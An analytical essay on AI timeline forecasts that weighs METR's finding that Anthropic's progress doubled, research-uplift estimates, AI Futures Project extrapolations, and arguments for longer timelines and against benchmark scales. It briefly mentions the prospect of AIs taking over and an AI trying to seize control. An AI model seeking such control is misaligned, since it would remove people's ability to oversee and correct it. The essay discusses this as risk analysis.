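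To find multipliers, researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time to think. Economists often model such a combination with a Cobb–Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If labour L and experiment compute K matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to L^½ × K^½. With K fixed, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

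The last step in the derivation accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Hiring and new chips made up for the growing difficulty at the old pace of progress. When progress speeds up, the difficulty grows faster but the human workforce doesn't grow any faster, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about tenfold after several months of faster progress, though it could be substantially more or less.

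A tenfold uplift is worth more than ten times the staff, because ten people working together don't get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. Ryan Greenblatt uses the same idea in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By his definition, a company with a fourfold uplift would be equally happy to trade its AI tools for having its technical staff work four times as fast.

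The uplift required depends on the exponents. Greenblatt's model uses 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, so discovering multipliers 2.5 to 3 times as fast takes an uplift of 5.3 to 7.4, compared with 6.3 to 9 under equal exponents. Anthropic's estimate in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview was much less favourable. Staff put their uplift at about fourfold, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much, or fortyfold. If uplift and pace are related by a power law, a tenfold uplift would raise the pace only to about 1.5 times its old value.

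Cotra's derivation assumes that METR's estimate of the pace is correct, so it cannot confirm that estimate. But it implies that AI was making Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster in October 2026, which can be checked against other evidence.

### How much faster do researchers work?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

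People have misjudged how much AI speeds up their work before. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a survey of Anthropic staff, partly because its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers. Answers also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

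The 20% slowdown is an outdated measure of AI's effect on programmers. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but so many developers refused to work without AI that the results were unreliable and probably made AI look less useful than it was (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

A newer METR trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this problem by letting everyone use AI. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

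This was a pilot on one task with a clear score, so the gain may be smaller on less clearly defined research. It also measures only the improvement from one model to another. If Opus 4.6 had already made people twice as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, infers uplift from how much code people produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI doesn't help with the other half, which includes thinking, writing and communicating. A Cobb–Douglas function then gives an uplift of 8^½, or about 2.8.

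That figure hardly depends on how well coding substitutes for the other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to the other tasks, and code output can rise eightfold only if coding has become enormously faster. If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce the same rise. Across Kwa's main range of assumptions, the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

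Differences in the code itself affect the estimate more. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, it falls to about 1.8 to 2.1. People may also be writing code they would never have bothered with before, because it now takes so little effort. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

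By his formula, reaching the tenfold figure with eight times the code would require AI to make all work other than coding 12.5 times faster, because (8 × 12.5)^½ = 10. Code output has probably risen since the spring, but even with 20 times the code, the other work would need to go five times faster. Much of that work requires judgement, where AI is weaker. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

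The measured uplifts cover earlier months or narrower tasks than Cotra's figure does, so they do not refute it. But apart from the Slack polls, none of them is close to ten.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Compute used for experiments may explain some of the gap. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for testing ideas. Using Greenblatt's exponents, Tadepalli finds that counting these chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

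The same assumption lowers the uplift needed for a doubled pace. If experiment compute rises in proportion to labour uplift, the exponents 0.55 and 0.45 add up to one, so discovering multipliers 2.5 to 3 times as fast requires an uplift of only 2.5 to 3, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is close to Kwa's estimate, but it depends on Anthropic having added chips that quickly, and an incentive to add them is weaker evidence than a count of the chips.

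Scarce chips matter even more for the future. A company can get many more automated researchers by improving its software, but someone has to build and pay for the hardware they need to test their ideas. If experiments are the bottleneck, the feedback loop cannot run much faster than the supply of chips allows.

But that supply is growing quickly. Kwa says computing power triples every year, which on Greenblatt's exponents multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year (3^0.45), even without help from AI. The money to buy more is growing too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. A shortage of chips could therefore weaken the feedback loop while progress stayed fast.

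Some of the apparent acceleration may be a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a family of larger models than Anthropic's earlier ones, scored well above the old trend in April 2026. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to AI. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fit the data quite well. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's later, unreleased models rule out a jump with no change in the rate of progress. They can both be right, because a jump would account for part of the 1.9, but progress after it would still be about 1.6 times as fast as before.

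A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, offers another explanation, which is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistants with that, because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models did not show a similar speedup until late 2025.

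METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, and METR thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. It disagrees with nostalgebraist about what is sustaining the faster pace now, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted its reasons. If nostalgebraist is right, progress could stay at the faster pace without accelerating further.

Benchmark tuning is harder to rule out from public evidence. Companies can train models with particular tests in mind, which raises scores faster than the ability to do research. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already score near the top. METR did not rely on benchmarks alone, but outsiders cannot see most of the other evidence.

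### The AI Futures Project's extrapolations

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's estimates to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. (Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Even the most aggressive version of their previous forecast, published less than three months earlier, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

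They then used six methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), able to replace a company's human researchers, will arrive.

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
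| Tom Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 |
| Runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The research-taste method extends the recent rate of AI progress in a straight line. It is cautious in one respect, because it leaves out any further speed-up from automation. But its date depends on how good AI's research taste is now and how quickly progress improves it, and both are hard to measure. The two dates come from different ways of handling uncertainty in values like these.

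The labour-uplift method gives the latest date, even though it relies on staff's reports of their own productivity, which the forecasters admit may be too optimistic. They also think that assuming exponential growth may be too conservative, and this method, too, leaves out the feedback from automation.

The third method uses an Anthropic graph showing the share of the company's research and development tasks at each level of automation. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the same kind of data and found that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This method also ignores the feedback from automation, which could speed up progress, but the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

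The forecasters infer that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently added more uplift than the one before, and the fourth method extends that increase. It gives a date of December 2027 if the self-reports are accurate, or July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago. Because the method extrapolates a change in a rate of change, small errors in the data can move the date a lot.

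Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, which would put SAR in 2027. Cotra gets a similar date for superintelligence from a naive extrapolation in which acceleration compounds. Davidson's result depends on a "software-only singularity", in which better software keeps accelerating progress without more chips. Anyone who thinks progress is limited by the compute available for experiments will reject that assumption, and therefore the date.

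The last method uses the project's full model, which includes the feedback from automation, and keeps only the runs in which AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Half of these runs reach SAR by February 2027. In the median run, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. A speed-up this large was very unlikely under the model, so the remaining runs come from its extremes, and the forecasters have not settled why the model was wrong. When they also required a speed-up by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

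Overall, all the forecasters expect SAR to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. They give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. The six methods agree, but their agreement is weaker support for these forecasts than it would be if the methods were independent. Most of them depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's assessment of it, so an error in either would shift several of the dates together.

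METR's own range allows for a large error. If Anthropic's pace is 1.3 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so a factor of 1.2 would have given forecasters little reason to change their dates. If the pace is three times the old one, the factor is about 2.4, well above the 1.7 behind the project's forecast.

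## The case for longer timelines

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepts that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but still expects transformative AI to be decades away. He argued this in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote at a machine-learning conference, and again in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). He thinks AI companies can build systems that improve themselves, but that people will need decades to put AI to full use. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor and published with the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Narayanan accepts that AI's effects will be on the scale of the industrial revolution, so he also forecasts transformative AI, but much later than people with short timelines do.

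*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that in late November Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who used to work at Epoch AI, still had a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that models will be superhuman at the engineering behind AI training within a few years, but doubts that this will make the models themselves very different in nature.

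This side of the debate has lost supporters in 2026. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster known for arguing against very short timelines, thought early in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected it by 2030 (Patel, 2026). In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

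80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes growing doubt about short timelines during 2025, followed in early 2026 by a rush of experts predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. Because opinion reversed twice in two years, the number of experts on each side is weak evidence, and the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

### Limits on money, power and data

Companies have increased the computing power used to train AI models three- to fourfold a year, and they cannot keep multiplying their spending forever. *METR Time Horizons*, the early-2026 essay that predicted a slowdown, argues that continuing at this rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If companies have not reached AGI by then, they will depend on making models and chips more efficient, which could take many more years. In a forecast based on this argument, the probability of AGI arriving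 has two peaks, one before about 2030 and another well after it.

Chip sales suggest how close the limit is. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, double what it took in a year earlier. That is about $460 billion a year. Three more annual doublings would bring it to $3.7 trillion in late 2029, and a fourth to $7.4 trillion, more than a fifth of what the American economy now produces in a year. Investors would stop paying long before that unless AI was earning money on a similar scale.

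Supplies of electricity and data are also limited. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that power and chip production were the tightest physical constraints on training, but that they would still allow a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030. Its researchers also estimated that year that companies would use up the public stock of human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

If any of these limits had taken effect in 2025 or 2026, chips should have become scarce and progress should have slowed. Chips did become scarce. In the spring of 2026, Todd found that chip rental prices, which normally fall by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first quarter, but he thought the company could not sustain that growth because there was not enough computing power to sell. However, the best models improved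 faster over the same period, so the shortage had not yet slowed their progress.

Todd suggests that rising chip prices could even be a sign of faster progress to come. A chip that rents for about $2 an hour can run roughly ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so each costs about 20 cents an hour. If AI could do the work of office staff who earn $50 an hour, companies would bid far more for chips, and the higher price would pay for building more of them. A chip shortage could therefore mean either that the industry is reaching its limits or that it is about to automate office work.

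The date of the spending limit matters as much as its existence. If the best models' time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 40 hours to about 25 working years by the end of 2029, before spending is likely to reach its limit. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it will reach only about nine working months by then. A spending limit around 2030 therefore supports long timelines mainly for people who also expect the trend to slow before then, or who think that even a 25-year horizon would not be enough.

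AI could also get around the limit by making much better use of existing chips. Erdil told Patel that this possibility, called a software-only singularity, is his main disagreement with Kokotajlo. In the version they discussed, AI might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not. Without it, progress has to wait for new chip factories and power stations.

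### Was reinforcement learning a one-time boost?

Reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind reasoning models, began as a tiny part of AI companies' training budgets, so they could expand it at little extra cost. If a company spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning, spending ten times as much on it raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes up half the budget, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and that another millionfold increase would cost a million times as much.

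On this view, the fast progress since 2024 was an easy gain that companies cannot repeat. The best guess in *METR Time Horizons* was that growth would begin to slow in 2026 and return to one doubling every seven months in 2027. Two years of 3.5-month doublings would still have left horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied, putting AI about two years ahead of that trend. Progress would then have continued at its former speed.

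The first part of the prediction has not yet come true. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. If growth had immediately returned to seven-month doublings, the best horizon a year later would have been about 17 hours, compared with about 57 hours under 3.5-month doublings. METR's figure for November 2026, about a working week, lies between the two but comes from a new set of tasks. It rules out an early return to the old rate but not a mild slowdown, though Epoch AI's index rose faster in this period than before. The prediction could still come true by the end of 2027.

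Commenters on the essay thought they already saw a slowdown in the 80% horizons. One noticed that these had risen no faster than the old trend since OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. Todd also found Opus 4.6 on or slightly below the trend at 80%, but slightly above it at 50%. This is weak support, because the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement.

People with short timelines can accept that the boost was temporary and still expect AI's contribution to research to replace it. The essay allowed for this, suggesting that if the fast pace lasted through 2027, models would have a six-month horizon by early 2028, long enough to make AI companies' research about twice as fast. METR judged that Anthropic was already progressing twice as fast in October 2026, when the best horizons were about a week, roughly 25 times shorter. If AI caused most of that acceleration, the feedback loop started before the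 boost wore off, but if Anthropic was mostly catching up with methods that OpenAI already had, the slowdown may only be delayed.

The boost also weakens the argument about money, because companies achieved it without increasing their total computing power any faster than before. Capabilities therefore depend less on spending than forecasters had thought. Another cheap method might have a similar effect, though nobody can predict when one will be found.

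### Abilities that models lack

New employees are often not much use at first, but become valuable by remembering corrections, learning from their mistakes and finding out how the workplace runs. A language model can keep notes, but its experience on a job doesn't change the model itself. Patel (2025) called the missing ability continual learning and made it his main reason for expecting AGI later than many of his guests did. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel argued that large companies had not rebuilt their work around AI because it was hard to get "normal humanlike labor" out of the models, not because managers were old-fashioned.

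In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) sees support for longer timelines in what AI companies buy. They pay other firms to build practice environments in which AI models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. If the companies were close to a model that learns as people do, they would have little reason to teach such skills one at a time, because the model could learn them on the job.

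Narayanan makes a related argument about creativity. People understand a problem better as they work on it, and they may be better able to solve it after a night's sleep. He thinks current models cannot do this, and that researchers who study continual learning mostly try to stop models from forgetting facts and skills. He says these hypotheses still need testing.

Narayanan has better evidence on reliability. Most people would call an agent 70% accurate whether it always succeeds on the same 70% of its tasks or fails at random on 30% of its attempts. The first kind of agent can do that 70% unsupervised, but the second cannot safely do any task unsupervised if mistakes are costly. His team measured this kind of consistency, how well agents cope with small changes, whether they can tell that they have failed, and how much damage their failures do. Across about two years of models from three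 leading companies, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

Experience may also be hard to replace on very long projects. A reader of Todd's essay disputed the idea that very long tasks draw on the same few skills as shorter ones. The reader's example was a junior programmer who can build a major feature over several weeks but cannot yet plan and guide a program of a million lines.

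If models lack these abilities, they should pass difficult tests long before they can take over whole jobs, and they did pass such tests in 2025 and 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor put dates on this expectation jointly with their best-known opponents, the *AI 2027* forecasters. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) reports that both groups expected models to max out existing benchmarks by 2028 but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. Models are maxing out the benchmarks ahead of schedule, since GPT-6 Astra had nearly a full score on FrontierMath's hardest tier by September 2026. It is too early to judge the prediction about routine tasks.

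Mowshowitz replies that once he has worked out how to get AI to do something, the problem stays solved, so people may need to teach each task only once. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) suggests that companies can pay people to record themselves doing any job and then train the next model on the recordings. Patel pointed out in 2025 that copies of a model could pool what they learned. An AI that learned on the job could therefore learn almost every job at once, and might become superintelligent in practice without any further breakthrough. His argument is a reason to expect AGI late, but the change could still be sudden once it came.

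Kokotajlo replies that he expects AI to automate AI research first, and the automated researchers to remove weaknesses such as slow learning soon afterwards. If he is right, the missing abilities will delay transformative AI only if AI research requires them.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) now thinks that models' poor learning does not hold back AI research, and this is largely why he changed his mind. He still holds that it makes them less productive in ordinary jobs. But he sees AI research as a matter of trying many things and keeping what measurably works, which current models are good at. He gives the example of mathematics, where models could barely solve school competition problems in 2024, but by autumn 2026 an OpenAI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask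 powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved the prize problem without that ability, and that companies need new theories much less than mathematicians do, because companies mainly want to know which training recipe works better. He cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier because many of the ideas were already there.

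Narayanan and Lambert are less impressed by this sort of research. Narayanan says that an AI that suggests changes to a model, tests them and keeps the good ones may be doing little more than automatically searching over settings, as programs have done for years. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas feed into AI would be a much greater achievement. He expects self-improvement to help most with speed and efficiency, which a computer can measure.

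The recent results in mathematics are evidence against part of Narayanan's case. In July he said models were nowhere near the flashes of insight that link distant fields, apart from a few exceptions in narrow areas. A Millennium Prize problem is not a narrow exception, and Patel credits the recent results to models combining ideas from different fields. But the problems were clearly stated and the answers could be checked, so the results don't show whether AI can decide which questions are worth asking. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. That is a fast rise, but Claude may well have taken on the easily checked work first.

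### Slow change in the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known argument would hold even if AI had all the abilities it now lacks. They divide the path from an invention to its economic effects into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies build products from them, early users try the products, and finally whole organisations change how they work. The last stage takes longest. When factories first got electricity, owners replaced their steam engines with electric ones but kept the old layout, and this did not work well. It took about 40 years to discover that power could go wherever it was needed, and to reorganise factories, jobs and training around the assembly line. Narayanan thinks this stage has not really started for AI, even among programmers.

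Even if AI makes one task much faster, the whole job may not speed up as much. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast. In medicine, the slowest step is clinical trials, which computers cannot skip and which often take 10 to 15 years.

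People who hold this view expect steep progress in AI alongside fairly ordinary employment, and that is roughly what has happened. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, predicted about a decade ago that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but their numbers have grown. The number of translators has stayed about level, although AI translation came close to human quality nearly ten years ago. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026) describes people taking up AI in "the most normal way imaginable". The supply of chips also limits how many jobs AI could do at once. Todd estimates that the world's AI chips could run only about 100 million workers of GPT-5's ability, or about 3% of the human workforce.

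Critics reply that past technologies always left something for people to do. theahura thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will eventually be able to do everything people can, including managing other AIs, and has heard no good explanation of why it could not. Companies staffed by such AIs would not need to retrain anyone. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong rebuttal, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but the reason for its popularity does not affect whether it is true.

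A more serious problem for the argument is that AI companies adopt their own products almost immediately. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 of AI coding work a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Hospitals and law firms can take decades to reorganise without delaying an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher.

Slow adoption can push back the date of transformative AI without lengthening anyone's life, unless it also keeps dangerous systems away from power. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that continues their essay, acknowledge that someone who wants to do harm with AI does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it. They hope better defences across society will protect people. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*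 (2026) they were answering, accepts their account of jobs but thinks the risks are abnormal. An AI that tried to seize control would not have to wait for the economy to adapt either, if it had the ability and the opportunity. As a political safeguard, Narayanan thinks people should refuse to let AIs own and run companies, whether or not the AIs have the right goals.

### Jobs, productivity and revenue

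US productivity figures support longer timelines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, which is close to the long-run average and at the low end of the range for the past two years. If AI were already making most office workers several times faster, productivity growth would be much higher.

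The figures for jobs are less clear. According to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), unemployment was only 4.0% in November, but hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in an economy with roughly 160 million jobs, and Goldman estimates that data-centre construction has added more jobs than these layoffs removed. The count may be too high, because in every case Narayanan and Kapoor examined, the company was short of money and found AI a convenient excuse. But it also leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire.

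Total output grew at a rapid annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the latest upward revision partly to investment in AI. Building data centres adds to output whether or not the AI inside them later makes anyone more productive. Workers' share of income may be a better sign of automation. The International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026) reports that pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of national income, so 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Automation would lower that share, but so would a run of high profits with other causes.

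Revenue growth is the best figure for shorter timelines. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Customers are unlikely to keep paying for AI that is no use to them. Part of the leading companies' eightfold annual growth in the spring of 2026 came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Todd warned that growth might slow once Anthropic could no longer gain ground on OpenAI. Revenue also shows only that customers find AI useful, and useful tools can earn a lot of money without replacing the people who use them.

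Both sides can say these figures fit their forecasts because they expected much the same economy at this stage. In their joint article, the two groups agreed that AI would work mostly as an ordinary tool until something like a strong AGI existed. In *AI 2027*, AI transforms research inside one company before it transforms the wider economy. Someone who expects automated AI research in 2027 and someone who expects full automation in 2040 could both have predicted an unemployment rate of about 4% in November 2026.

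## Do benchmark trends measure the work that matters?

Forecasters with very different AI timelines can agree about today's unemployment rate but disagree about what benchmarks measure. Most benchmarks consist of work that a computer can check, such as code that has to run or a sum with one right answer. Anyone who extends METR's trend line to 2028 is assuming that progress on this kind of work brings progress in the abilities that would let AI run a research programme or a company. Some critics doubt this assumption. Gregory Lewis raises a more basic doubt about whether benchmarks measure amounts of ability at all.

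### A scale without equal units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale for AI ability on which every step stands for the same amount of improvement. On a temperature scale, the step from 10°C to 11°C is as large as the step from 30°C to 31°C, so it makes sense to say that a kettle is warming faster than it was a minute ago. By contrast, someone who gets six out of ten in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better. Test scores only rank people, and a ranking isn't enough to support a claim that progress is exponential or speeding up.

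In a hypothetical example of the problem, five models released at six-month intervals take the same test. Lewis finds that on METR's tasks, each additional six percentage points of score goes with about one doubling of the time horizon, and the example uses the same rate.

| Month of release | Tasks passed | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1 hour |
| 6 | 46% | 2 hours |
| 12 | 52% | 4 hours |
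| 18 | 58% | 8 hours |
| 24 | 64% | 16 hours |

Progress is linear when plotted by score but exponential when plotted in hours, even though the models and their answers are the same. In hours, the last step is as large as all the progress before it.

By Lewis's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If hours measured ability directly, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis takes this as a sign that hours are the wrong unit for ability, even if they are useful for other purposes.

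His explanation is that the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty. He can recall the twelve times table much faster than a child who hasn't memorised it can work it out, but he would need weeks with the textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in maths could answer vastly faster. Roughly,

T ∝ 10^(D − A)

where T is the time taken, D is the difficulty of the task and A is the ability of the person doing it. If the difficulty that AI can handle rises by the same amount each year, the human time for those tasks multiplies by the same factor each year. The exponential then comes from how people slow down on hard tasks, and AI itself may be improving at a steady rate. Lewis admits that this is partly a matter of taste. Time may be the natural currency of ability after all, in which case a child who goes from times tables to a doctorate has also improved exponentially.

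On this account, a task's length depends on the group of people doing it. The horizon in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* falls to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has a similar weakness. Its basic equation is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve. With α set to one, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. These sizes come from the shape of the curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention, and Lewis says that other curves can fit the data just as well. He concedes that another curve would barely change the overall picture.

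He worries more about which tests go into the index. People write new benchmarks to distinguish between the newest models, and since 2024 they have mostly written tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. By his estimate, these newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's suite also combines two kinds of task: very short software actions, which make up the easiest quarter, and longer projects in which one mistake can ruin the result. If a project has 20 steps, raising the success rate on each step from 95% to 98% raises the success rate on the whole project from 36% to 67%. Scores began to climb faster at about the point where models progressed from the short actions to the longer projects.

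So part of the acceleration in 2024 may have come from the tests. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so it has no such join, and it showed no acceleration, as we would expect if Lewis's explanation is right. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, and the two causes are hard to separate because reasoning models arrived at the same time as the new tests. But the ECI and METR's horizons may share a distortion, so the acceleration in both is weaker confirmation that progress sped up than it seems.

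### What a forecast needs from its scale

A forecaster can accept nearly all of this and still extrapolate. Suppose some milestone requires the ability of the last model in the table. A straight line through the scores reaches that model's 64% in month 24, and an exponential curve through the horizons reaches its 16 hours in the same month. Relabelling the scale changes the shape of the curve but not the date. A forecast of a date therefore needs a measure that rises predictably and some idea of the level at which the milestone falls, but the measure doesn't need equal units.

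Time horizons do fairly well by that standard. The score in the example would reach its maximum of 100% three years after the last model, whereas hours have no upper limit. AI also became able to do week-long software tasks slightly earlier than METR had forecast from its trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

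This answer supports claims about dates but not claims about speed. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR's main public evidence was a steeper slope on Anthropic's version of the ECI. "Twice as fast" means little unless a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down. Converting the gains into effective compute would help, because a doubling of compute is the same factor at any level, but Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress that outsiders would need for the conversion.

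It also doesn't give the level at which the milestone falls, which forecasters mostly guess. One way to avoid guessing is to measure progress in the terms that define the milestone. An Automated Coder is defined by what a company would give up to keep its AI, and OpenAI asked its researchers a very similar question in the autumn, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical and concerned research teams, so 40% doesn't mean that AI is two-fifths of the way to an Automated Coder. If OpenAI repeats the survey, though, forecasters can use the trend in the answers without converting from hours or index points.

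A single scale also averages over abilities that may not rise together. Lee splits the ECI by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 despite a lower overall score. Researchers call such uneven abilities "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. If a milestone depends on the weakest of several necessary abilities, a forecast based on their average will put its date too early.

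### Tasks that call for judgement

AI is most likely to be weak at judgement, meaning choosing what to do and recognising whether it was worth doing. METR has known for some time that its tasks overstate AI's ability in this respect. Its results page describes them as much "cleaner" than most paid work. The agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

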